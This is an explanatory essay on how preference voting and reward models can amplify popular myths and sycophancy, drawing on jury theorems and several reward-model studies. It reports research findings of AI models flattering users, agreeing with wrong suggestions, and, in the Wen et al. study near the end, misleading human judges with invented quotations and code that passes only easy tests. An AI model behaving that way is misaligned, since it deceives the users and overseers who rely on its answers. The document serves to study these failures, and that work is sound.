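Pooling opinions can still be a good way to find the truth, according to a well-known mathematical argument that some defenders of arguments from popularity rely on. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first version in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the modern form. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with the probability approaching 100%.

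The reason is the law of large numbers. In a big enough group, the share of correct votes will be close to each voter's probability of being right. If that probability is above one half, the correct votes will almost certainly be a majority. If it is below one half, the same reasoning makes the majority almost certainly wrong:

| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
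|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

In the ten-per-cent example, a randomly chosen rater is right with probability 0.4, so the last column applies. It shows the same effect in voting that raising the number of votes from 100 to 10,000 had on the reward gap.

Raters' accuracy could well be 60% or higher when averaged over all the questions they might face, rather than measured on one picked because most of them get it wrong. But with accuracy averaged this way, their votes are no longer independent, which the theorem also requires.

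### Why shared causes limit what numbers can add

People who have never met can hold correlated opinions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) explain this in *Independent Opinions?* through common causes, meaning anything that influences more than one person's opinion. In one of their examples, sunny weather makes jurors see the good in a defendant. Even if the jurors vote in secret and never speak to each other, one vote of "innocent" makes another more likely, because it suggests that the sun is out.

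Raters share many influences. Two who live in different countries may have picked up the ten-per-cent claim from the same film. They also read the same two answers, so a confident tone or familiar phrase in one can sway them both. If one rater gets the question wrong, that suggests something misleading is at work, so the next rater is more likely to get it wrong too. AI judges' errors also tend to be correlated.

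One way to rescue the theorem would be to hold fixed the common causes, such as shared evidence, so that the remaining differences between people are individual and plausibly independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in the handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, argue that the theorem's other condition, that each person is more likely to be right than wrong, can then fail. Some shared evidence is misleading, and people who rely on it are more often wrong than right. In their example, an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer in a security-camera recording. Each juror who watches the recording will probably get the verdict wrong, so adding jurors makes a wrongful conviction more likely.

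The two conditions are therefore hard to meet together. People may be right more often than not over a broad range of questions, but their errors are correlated. Their errors may be independent on a single question with its evidence fixed, but then nothing guarantees that they are usually right.

The two philosophers propose a more modest theorem in place of Condorcet's. It assumes that votes are independent given their common causes, and it requires only that favourable circumstances be at least as frequent as equally unfavourable ones. For example, questions that each person gets right 70% of the time must be at least as common as those that each person gets right 30% of the time. Under these conditions, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, the limit is the probability that the shared circumstances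 favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

Even a modest shared influence can set such a limit. The handbook chapter considers groups where each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise votes independently. If p is a voter's own accuracy, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows only if the probability of copying is below 1 − 1/(2p). For p = 0.6, this is about 17%. Above that level, enough voters copy a wrong leader to make the majority wrong, so even a million voters are no more accurate than the leader. A popular video could influence a pool of raters in the same way.

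### What pooling achieved on 1,200 claims

One large experiment gives an idea of how much pooling helps in practice. Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, asked 376 Americans to judge 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half true and half false. The claims covered history, geography, science, politics, sport and the arts. One was that the first handheld digital calculator dates from the 1960s. Participants had 20 seconds per claim to click on a scale from 0% to 100% showing how probable they thought it was. Everybody judged every claim, giving 451,200 ratings.

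The researchers then combined the ratings in several ways and checked the results against the known answers:

| Method | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen person | about 62% |
| Majority vote, 10 or more people | close to 70% |
| Average of the probabilities, 100 people | about 75% |
| Average of the log-odds, 50 or more people | about 77% |
| Model that infers each person's reliability, 50 or more people | about 83% |

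The majority did only slightly better than a randomly chosen individual. If 101 people were each right 62% of the time and their errors were independent, as Condorcet assumed, the majority would be right about 99% of the time. Stinson and colleagues found other evidence of dependence. When they combined the ratings with a formula that assumes independence, the results were far too confident.

A simple example reproduces the first two figures. Suppose that on 70% of the claims, what people have generally heard points towards the truth, and each person is right 80% of the time. On the other 30%, it points the wrong way, and each person is right only 20% of the time. The average individual is right 62% of the time. A majority of 11 people is right on just under 70% of the claims, and no larger group exceeds 70%. These proportions are invented and others would fit as well, but they show how a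 crowd can be right more often than its average member while being almost certainly wrong on a large minority of questions.

The figure of 70% also means that the majority was wrong on roughly three claims in ten. Some of those will be true claims that most people rejected, rather than popular errors. The rate could be quite different for the questions people ask chatbots, because the researchers did not select the claims for being common myths and the participants had no time to look anything up. The sample was also not representative. Participants had a median age of 25, 82% were white, and 128 of the 504 paid participants did not complete all six sessions.

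Averaging log-odds, the last step before modelling individuals, gives extra influence to people who are nearly certain. It raised accuracy from about 70% to 77%, so a good part of the total improvement came from asking people how sure they were. Preference votes often lack that information, or developers discard it.

Inferring each person's reliability added about another six points without needing an answer key. The algorithm uses its current guesses about which claims are true to estimate how each person tends to rate true and false claims, then uses those estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats. A person whose ratings bear no relation to the inferred truth loses influence, and the ratings of someone who is consistently wrong count in reverse. The result was about as accurate as a method that corrected each person's ratings using the correct answers to 600 other claims. Applying the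 same correction to everyone brought no gain, so the benefit came from accounting for differences between people.

This is encouraging, but it would be hard to apply to preference data. The algorithm needs many judgements from each person, which a developer with a small workforce would have. It also needs several people to judge the same claim. A dataset with one vote per pair doesn't provide that unless someone first identifies which pairs depend on the same fact. A version restricted to yes-or-no judgements also performed significantly worse than one that used probabilities.

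The algorithm still misjudged about one claim in six. Without an answer key, it can only learn whom to trust by comparing people's judgements across many claims. It can overrule a majority if the people who seem reliable elsewhere disagree with it, as the Americans who had taken many neuroscience courses mostly would on the ten-per-cent claim. It can't do this when the reliable people share the error. University teachers would probably do well on a general-knowledge test, but nearly three quarters of those in the Ecuadorian survey accepted a version of the brain myth. The algorithm would learn to trust such people from their answers to other questions, and would then mark the myth as true.

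## What reward models favour

The calculations so far dealt with one question at a time. But a reward model has to score answers to prompts that no rater saw, and the votes don't determine how. After training on votes for the ten-per-cent myth, it may give that claim a high score wherever it appears. It may instead learn something broader, for example to give a higher score to any answer that agrees with the user. Or it may reward confident, tidy writing, in which case the myth scores well only when it is written that way. The same votes could produce any of these patterns, but each would lead to different mistakes later.

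### What 15,000 votes rewarded

Much of the later work on this question starts from the 2023 experiments of Sharma and colleagues. They took 15,000 random pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 preference data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used the features to predict the rater's choice:

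P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the feature's weight, estimated from the votes. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the reward gap split into 23 parts.

The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the votes the researchers had held back, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (72%). Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of a win, though not always the strongest. Truthful answers were also more likely to win. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so an answer that differed only in agreeing with the user would win at most about 56% of the time.

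That effect is modest, and the way Anthropic collected the votes complicates its interpretation. The crowdworkers held the conversations themselves and then chose between the answers, so the user and the rater were the same person. A vote that seems to reward agreement with the user may just reflect the rater's own belief. But the reward model receives only the text. If a rater's belief shows in the prompt, the easiest pattern to learn is that answers should match the prompt, so these votes could teach sycophancy. If most raters share a belief but never mention it, the pattern left in the data is that a certain claim tends to win, which could teach the model to defer to the majority.

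### The test on misconceptions

Sharma and colleagues also examined the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, a chatbot from 2023. The reward model had learned from human votes on helpfulness and AI judgements on harmlessness. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from either TruthfulQA, a question set designed to draw false answers out of language models, or a podcast that debunks health fads, and GPT-4 generated the rest. The researchers then sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, according to the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true.

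In every prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers wrote a bare correction and had a model write two other answers, one that corrected the user with an explanation and one that agreed with the user persuasively. To make the agreeing answer as appealing as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that another reward model scored highest.

The reward model scored an answer agreeing with the misconception above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. The agreeing answer usually scored lower than a correction that included an explanation, but it still scored higher 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. The 95% figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because it compares a correction with no supporting detail to the best of thousands of polished arguments. The 45% figure is more troubling, since both answers gave reasons.

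Five crowdworkers then judged each pair, choosing between the answer that agreed with the misconception and the explained correction. They had no internet access and were not the users who held the misconceptions. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably when the misconceptions were harder. Collecting more of these votes would therefore have improved the reward model only up to a point.

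Adding a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation made the reward model's choices more truthful, so its ordinary scores evidently did not reflect all the information it had about which answers were true. When the researchers used those ordinary scores to pick the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic, about 75% of the picks for the hardest misconceptions were sycophantic. With a perfect judge, it would have been about 25%.

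This experiment can't separate sycophancy from majority deference, because the user always stated the false belief and both explanations predict a high score for it. The difficulty scale records what Claude 2 found plausible, which differs from popularity because an obscure error can also be plausible. A version in which the user asks the question without giving an opinion would be closer to the ten-per-cent example.

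### Agreement in newer reward models

Later tests better rule out the possibility that the reward model doesn't know the correct answer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, keeping only those for which a reward model scored the correct answer highest. They then added the user's suggestion to the prompt.

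| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

An ideal reward model would have 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last. The four newer models do better than DeBERTa overall, but even the best of them gave a user's wrong answer the top score on about a quarter of the questions it otherwise got right.

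The broad rule explains these results better than memory for particular errors does, because the wrong suggestions swayed the reward models across several subjects even though they were not selected for being popular. Shapira and colleagues call this kind of rule an "agreement is good" heuristic. It may be hard to remove because it is often useful, since users' suggestions are sometimes right. Fein and colleagues tried deleting the direction in the reward models' internal activations that corresponded to agreement, but this could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without causing other problems, such as less agreement with correct ones.

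### Departures from the majority

A reward model that copied its raters would rank two answers as most people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models do this, using pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. They had a language model rewrite an answer to make it longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering to the user or vaguer. Because rewriting can introduce other changes, they then had the model undo the change in a second rewrite, and compared the two rewritten versions. Three people judged each of 100 pairs for each feature, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

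Across the five features, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. For jargon and vagueness, the rate was above 50%, about what random choices would produce.

Three judges are a noisy measure of what most people prefer, though. If the population split 60/40 on every pair, a majority of three would pick the less popular answer 35% of the time. Even a model that always chose the more popular answer would then disagree with the researchers' labels in 35% of evaluations, so little can be concluded from the 39.4% alone.

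The direction of the disagreements is better evidence. On average, the presence of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. Noise in the human labels would pull the first number towards zero but would not change its sign. A difference between the new judges and the original raters doesn't fully explain the disagreements either, because for length, vagueness and flattery, the correlations with human choices were much the same in the training data as in the new judgements.

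Part of the explanation may be that a reward model turns a slight preference in its training data into a consistent choice. When only one answer in a training pair contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this to a reward gap of about 0.18, so the answer with jargon will always score higher if the two are otherwise equal. The same would happen with a myth that 54% of raters believed.

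The reward models picked the flattering answer about as often as people did, but not on the same prompts, so they still disagreed with the majority of people on about 40% of the pairs. Three general-purpose language models acting as judges picked the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for people. Replacing human raters with such judges could make the data more sycophantic.

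So reward models don't simply inherit what most raters think, at least on style. A myth full of impressive terminology might therefore outscore a plain correction even when most raters know better, and a well-organised correction might outscore a myth that 60% of raters believe. But none of the five features concerns whether a claim is true, so the experiment doesn't show how closely reward models follow the majority on facts.

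### Confidence, length and coherence

Reward models also give lower scores to answers that express doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Between two wrong answers, all five models favoured the one stated plainly over the hesitant one. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) similarly reports that, when answers had a numerical confidence score attached, every reward model tested gave higher rewards for high confidence, to varying degrees.

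This complicates the earlier example in which a hedge scored higher than both the myth and the blunt truth. That hedge reported doubts among scientists, whereas the phrase in this experiment expresses the speaker's own doubt, and reward models may score the two differently. If they penalise both, the myth gains an advantage whenever the correction needs a caveat.

Older reward models tended to favour longer answers, but some newer ones favour shorter ones. Fein and colleagues gave reward models short and padded versions of correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 and 477 words. The older DeBERTa model was more likely to rank a correct solution above a wrong one when the correct solution was padded. Several newer models were more likely to do so when it was short, probably because their developers had overcorrected for the old bias when selecting training data. A current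 reward model could therefore lower the score of a thorough debunking because of its length, whereas an older one would have raised it.

Coherence may affect reward models' scores more than either truth or majority belief. Xu, Dong and Wang (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, found that deleting the problem from a reasoning task barely changed the scores, while altering numbers or disrupting the solution's flow changed them a lot. A reward model that works this way mainly measures whether an answer is coherent, so it could score the ten-per-cent claim highly.

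### What the base model contributes

A reward model usually starts as a language model, and some of its preferences predate its training on human preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

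Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement, while those built on Gemma did so for words about relationships. The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that the original pretrained models assigned to the words. When they trained their own reward models, using identical data and settings for both families, the difference persisted.

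A reward model can therefore favour "Freedom" even if no rater voted for it. If the same applies to factual claims, which this work did not test, a reward model could pick up the ten-per-cent myth from web text and reward it even if most raters rejected it. Training would then make the myth more common than it was in the base policy. We would expect the same increase from majority deference, so a comparison with the base policy would not be enough to show that the votes caused it. The stricter test described earlier, with two pools of raters, would still work if both reward models had the same starting point, because they would inherit the same myths.

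### Opinions and facts

For questions of opinion, researchers have already compared rewards with surveys. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, took 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, together with a second dataset, PRISM, that records the backgrounds of people who chatted with language models. Seven open reward models scored each possible answer, and Elle converted the scores into shares:

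share of option c = e^r(c) / (sum of e^r over all the options)

Elle converted each reward model's scores for the answer options into shares, using a formula that is the same as Bradley-Terry when there are two options. Elle then measured how closely these shares matched those of the respondents, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For all PRISM respondents together, the result ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 depending on the reward model. Some of that range may only reflect how far apart each model's scores are. A model whose scores hardly differ produces nearly equal shares, which can resemble a divided public by accident.

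The reward models were more consistent in which social groups they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions. The best matches were people from the American South and people with less formal education. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group made little difference.

Elle points out that these questions have no correct answers. If 60% of the public favours a policy, a reward model that produces a 60/40 split is representative, which some developers might want. The same split would be an error on a factual question, such as whether people use only ten per cent of their brains, even if 60% of the public believed that myth.

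*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) found that the two kinds of question are harder to keep apart in training. The researchers first used three reward models trained on ordinary preference data to score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The researchers then trained new reward models on true and false statements instead of preferences, using four datasets and three model sizes. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements still scored higher on average.

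The datasets contained very little politics (about 2% of TruthfulQA and under 1% of each of the others), and the researchers removed what they found. They also checked whether the lean came from phrasing that true and left-leaning statements share. A simple model of short word sequences reproduced the lean for one dataset, a set of basic facts written by language models, but not for the other three. The cause is still unclear. The lean was strongest on climate, energy and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Some climate statements may contain factual claims, in which case a higher score for one side is not necessarily a bias.

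A reward model can score one side of an issue higher without having learned to do so from raters' opinions. So if its scores match a group's views, that is weak evidence that the group's votes caused the match.

### Accuracy on facts

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains the standard test of reward models on facts. Its factuality section has 475 prompts, mostly questions that real users had asked chatbots. Each prompt has one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, and a reward model is correct on a prompt if it scores the accurate answer highest. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The 21 top-ranked systems, which include some general-purpose language models acting as judges, scored between 67.4% and 87.2%.

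Reward models recognise factual errors fairly well, at least when the user has not endorsed one. Skywork's Llama-based model scored 84.6% here, but the same model agreed with 31% of users' wrong suggestions in the experiment by Fein and colleagues. AllenAI's model scored 74.3% here and agreed with 58% in that experiment. Results also depended on the preference data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two collections and found that the Tülu mix gave better results on facts, while the Skywork mix was better for safety and for staying on topic.

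A reward model's scores can closely follow the content of an answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives a small example, in which a model that can score an answer as it unfolds rates replies to a question about the capital of Italy. "Rome" gets the highest score. When the reply adds that Rome is also known as The Eternal City, the score drops, then partly recovers once the addition turns out to be true. The score also falls when the reply calls Rome The City of Love, which is false.

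However, the 87.2% does not measure success against popular errors. The wrong answers in *RewardBench 2* are ordinary mistakes by language models or subtle errors that the researchers told a model to insert. Two language models judged which answers were accurate, and the test included a question only if they agreed. If both accepted a myth, the test would count the myth as accurate and penalise a reward model for preferring the correction.

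*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines several rewards designed for factual accuracy and concludes that they credit length, format or brevity more than the accuracy that benchmarks measure. One of them, FactGRPO, can give a model a higher reward for adding true claims that are irrelevant to the question. Another, KnowRL, relies partly on looking up Wikipedia pages by title, which fails for open-ended questions because they don't come with a title.

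### Rewards and surveys of belief

No published study appears to compare reward scores with survey data on what people believe to be true. The nearest experiment tested language models rather than reward models, and looked at how well known an answer is rather than how many people believe it. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions on which all three wrong options are better known than the right one. In every model family tested, correctness was negatively correlated with the popularity of the chosen option, with average correlations between −0.76 and −0.95. But the design produces much of that correlation, since any wrong answer is necessarily more popular than the right one. A more informative test would be whether errors become more frequent as the wrong options become better known.

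Elle's method would suit the missing comparison. A researcher could write a false and a true answer for each item in a survey of myths, matched for length and tone and with no opinion from the user, and then compare the reward gap with the share of people who accept the myth. If a reward model copied the American adults in the brain survey described earlier, its gaps should look like this:

| False claim | Share accepting it | Predicted reward gap, false minus true |
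|---|---|---|
| People use only ten per cent of their brains | 36% | −0.58 |
| Sugary drinks and snacks make children less attentive | 59% | 0.36 |
| Seeing letters backwards is a common sign of dyslexia | 76% | 1.15 |

A reward model that tracked the truth would have a negative gap in all three rows. If the gaps instead followed the probabilities that the model gave each claim before preference training, the myths would more likely have come from web text. Three claims are far too few to tell these patterns apart. The test would require dozens, including some myths that hardly anybody believes. It would also require asking the raters who cast the votes what they believe, since survey volunteers are a poor substitute, and only the developers can ask them.

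## How training against the reward changes answers

A reward model only scores answers, so the ten-per-cent myth reaches more users only if training makes the language model write it more often. The size of that increase depends on the reward gap, how often the model already wrote the myth, and how hard the developer optimises. Shapira and colleagues derive the exact relation for an idealised version of this last training stage.

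### Reward against distance from the base policy

Training usually looks for the distribution of answers, π, with the highest value of

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the base policy, and it is zero if the two are identical. The number β sets the optimisation pressure. When β is small, the penalty for moving is heavy and the model stays close to the base policy. When β is large, moving is cheap. For each prompt x, the best possible solution is

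π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Training multiplies the base probability of each answer y by e^(β r), where r is its reward, and then divides by Z(x) so the probabilities add up to 100%. An answer with a base probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward.

If the model gives only the false answer or the true one, only the gap between their rewards matters. In the example the gap is 0.41, and e^0.41 is about 1.5, the ratio of 60 votes to 40. Training multiplies the odds of the false answer by about 1.5 at β = 1 and by about 1.5^5, or 7.6, at β = 5.

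| Optimisation pressure | Myth starts at 30% | Myth starts at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 39.1% | 3.0% |
| β = 5 | 76.5% | 13.4% |
| β = 10 | 96.1% | 54.1% |
| β = 20 | 99.9% | 98.5% |

A model that started by writing the two answers equally often would repeat the myth 60% of the time at β = 1, the same as the share of raters who believe it. Stronger pressure exaggerates the majority belief, so at β = 5 the same model would repeat the myth about 88% of the time.

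The last column shows that confidence in the truth partly protects a model. Shapira and colleagues say it effectively eliminates the effect, which holds under weak pressure, but by β = 10 even a myth that began at 2% has become the more common answer.

Real training may well use that much pressure. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically give the KL penalty a weight of 0.01 to 0.1, which corresponds to a β of 10 to 100. With an 80/20 split among raters and no preference in the base policy, a β of 10 would already produce the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. These figures assume that training reaches the optimum, but in practice developers stop earlier. They also assume that the rewards keep the scale of the Bradley-Terry fit. So a model trained with a β of 10 may not have moved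 as far as the table suggests.

Exaggerating the majority's preference is sometimes useful. Slocum and colleagues point out that much of the disagreement among raters in Anthropic's 2022 preference data is probably random. If so, leaning towards the majority removes mistakes, much as enlarging a jury does under the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem. But when most raters share a false belief, the same exaggeration makes that belief more common in the model's answers.

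*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) highlights the other factor in the formula, the base policy. In its tests of older models, two answers were sampled for each prompt, and the model often gave one of them nearly all of the pair's probability. Moderate training then leaves the less probable answer with almost no chance, whatever the raters think of it. This preserves an answer the model already strongly favours, whether it is true or a myth learned from web text. Suppose the base policy writes the myth 98% of the time, and enough raters check the claim to lower the myth's share of the votes to 45%. At β = 5, the trained model would still write the myth about 95% of the time.

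The lopsided pairs probably overstate how sure models are of their facts, though. Each pair consists of two exact wordings, and one can be far less probable than the other just because it is longer.

### When a behaviour becomes more common

Real models write many versions of each answer, with different rewards. To cover this case, Shapira and colleagues let g be 1 for answers that show some behaviour and 0 for the rest, and prove that

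share after training − share before = Cov(g, e^(β r)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the base policy's answers. If answers with the behaviour tend to have larger weights e^(β r) than answers without it, the covariance is positive and the behaviour becomes more common. The paper applies this to agreement with a user's false belief, and derives the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop such agreement from becoming more common. The theorem also covers majority deference, because g could mark answers that repeat a popular error.

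For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the right-hand side becomes

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the behaviour's share under the base policy, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of answers with and without the behaviour. If the true answer's reward is set to zero and β = 1, the share increases by 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.5 − 1) / 1.15, or about 0.09, which is the rise from 30% to 39% in the table.

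Under very weak pressure, the condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards, so the myth spreads if false answers score higher on average. Under stronger pressure, the highest-scoring answers count for more, and the direction can reverse. Shapira and colleagues give a general construction for this reversal. As an illustration, suppose that every false answer has a reward of 1, while 95% of the true answers have a reward of 0 and the other 5%, which explain the point unusually well, have a reward of 3. Because the false answers have the higher average, a myth that starts at 30% of answers rises to 37% at β = 1. At β = 2, the best true answers count for enough that the myth falls to 13%. A few unusually persuasive versions of the myth could have the opposite effect.

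### From votes to the average gap

The average reward gap in turn depends on the votes. Only comparisons between a false answer and a true one bear on it directly, and Shapira and colleagues call these mixed pairs. For each mixed pair, take the log-odds that a rater prefers the false answer, then average over all the pairs:

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that the false answer wins

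If the Bradley-Terry formula correctly describes the raters' choices, this mixed-pair bias statistic equals the average reward gap. With one false answer and one true answer, it is 0.41, as before.

Because B averages log-odds, it can be negative even when false answers win most of their comparisons. Suppose nine in ten false answers win 60% of their comparisons, and the tenth is so garbled that it wins only 1%. The false answers then win 54% of the time overall, yet B is −0.09. Very weak training would make the myth slightly rarer, mostly by reducing the garbled version. Stronger training, at β = 1, would nearly eliminate that version and raise the myth's share of answers from 30% to about 37%. The sign of B is therefore a less reliable guide to the finished model than to the first small step of training.

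The statistic B can also mislead when the Bradley-Terry formula fits the votes badly, as it did in the earlier example with a hedge. Shapira and colleagues construct four answers for which B is 0.32 but the fitted gap is −0.07. They also prove that a positive B guarantees a positive gap if B is large enough compared with the formula's average error on mixed pairs.

### Picking the best of several drafts

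The theorem for best-of-N selection, in which a developer keeps the highest-scoring of N drafts, looks similar:

share among selected answers − share before = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given draft. With 16 drafts, the chance that none of the other 15 scores higher is U^15. This is 0.86 for a draft at the 99th percentile and about 0.00003 for one in the middle, so a middling answer is almost never selected.

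In the two-answer example, every false draft scores higher than every true one, so the user sees the myth unless all N drafts are true. If each draft has a 30% chance of stating the myth, generating four drafts raises the chance that the user sees it to 76%. If each draft has a 2% chance, four drafts raise it to only 8%, but 64 drafts raise it to 73%.

In this calculation, best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, so a myth believed by 51% of raters would do as well as one believed by 99%. Real drafts also differ in style and detail, which can outweigh a small difference between the claims' scores. Even so, selection can turn a slight majority among raters into nearly uniform answers.

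### Measured gaps on prompts that state a belief

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding pressure from the user to questions from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and similar sources. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and tentatively guesses that it can. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

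For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to put factual accuracy first. They scored the answers with three open reward models trained on human preferences. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score. This share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, the largest of which was about 17 times the size of the smallest.

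The reward therefore favoured correcting the user on most prompts, but on a large minority it would push a model towards the user's mistake. The exact share is uncertain because the two instructions may also have changed the tone and length of the answers, which the researchers did not control for, and because not every prompt contains a factual error. In one of the three random examples the paper prints, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

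The researchers then tested whether the gaps predict behaviour. They sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap, had a different model draft answers, and kept the highest-scoring draft for each prompt. As the number of drafts rose, the kept drafts agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on the rest.

That result follows partly from the test's design, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the winning answers. But the test also shows that a gap measured on one model's instructed answers carried over to another model's ordinary answers. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before, which fits the theory but is a single comparison.

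All these prompts state the user's belief, and none of the measurements involve the raters' beliefs. Like the earlier test on misconceptions, these measurements can't distinguish sycophancy from deference to majority belief.

Still, the results offer weak evidence that an answer's popularity had a modest effect on the rewards. TruthfulQA is largely about common misconceptions, whereas a wrong answer to a trivia question need not be popular. If raters' shared beliefs had a large effect on the rewards, false suggestions should have scored noticeably better on TruthfulQA than on trivia questions, but Shapira and colleagues describe the rates as similar across the benchmarks. The evidence is weak because the questions also differ in other ways, such as how likely a reward model is to have learned the answer.

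### Raters who share the user's mistake

Raters may reward agreement with a false belief because they find a supportive answer more pleasant, even when they don't share the belief. Or they may hold the same false belief and vote for the answer they think is true. Shapira and colleagues call the second explanation self-agreement, and it links sycophancy to the raters' own beliefs.

Self-agreement should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because the user and the rater then have the same beliefs. The researchers call this author-coupled labelling and conjecture that it produces more sycophantic models than labelling by independent raters. Anthropic's 2022 data were author-coupled, as are votes on public websites where visitors ask their own questions. To test the conjecture, a developer could collect prompts in which people reveal a belief and have both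 the writers and a separate group of raters judge the same pairs of answers. The developer would then train one reward model on each set of votes and compare the gaps.

For popular errors, however, independent raters would solve only part of the problem. Suppose that everybody votes according to their own belief, and that 60% of people believe the brain myth while 5% believe some obscure error:

| What the user says | Votes for the false answer, writer judges | Votes for the false answer, others judge |
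|---|---|---|
| States the brain myth | 100% | 60% |
| Rejects the brain myth | 0% | 60% |
| States the obscure error | 100% | 5% |

When users judge the answers in their own conversations, their votes follow their beliefs, and a reward model could learn to agree with whoever is asking. When other people judge, the obscure error loses nearly all its support, but the myth keeps a majority, even in conversations where the user has rejected it. Having other people judge would then replace sycophancy with deference to the majority.

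The test could also show how much each explanation matters. If raters prefer answers that match their own beliefs, independent labelling should reduce agreement with obscure errors far more than agreement with popular ones. If they mainly like supportive answers, the error's popularity should make little difference. Nobody appears to have run this comparison.

### Convincing answers and correct ones

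*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined what people think of a model's answers after training. The experiment trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to solve programming problems. For the questions, it used two reward models, a general one trained on public preference votes and a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of arguments for and against an answer. For programming, a solution earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, which roughly imitated how people check code.

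The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Change in answers approved | Wrong answers judged correct, before and after |
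|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings while correctness barely changed. The trained models became better at defending wrong answers. They invented more plausible quotations, contradicted themselves less often, and wrote programs that failed the full set of tests but passed the few that people thought to try. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for correctness, correctness improved and the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose much less.

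Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for this experiment. The code cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86 to 88% of cases, and it never passed the stories to the reward models. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time. They then repeated one of the three settings with a newer model, gave it the complete stories and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

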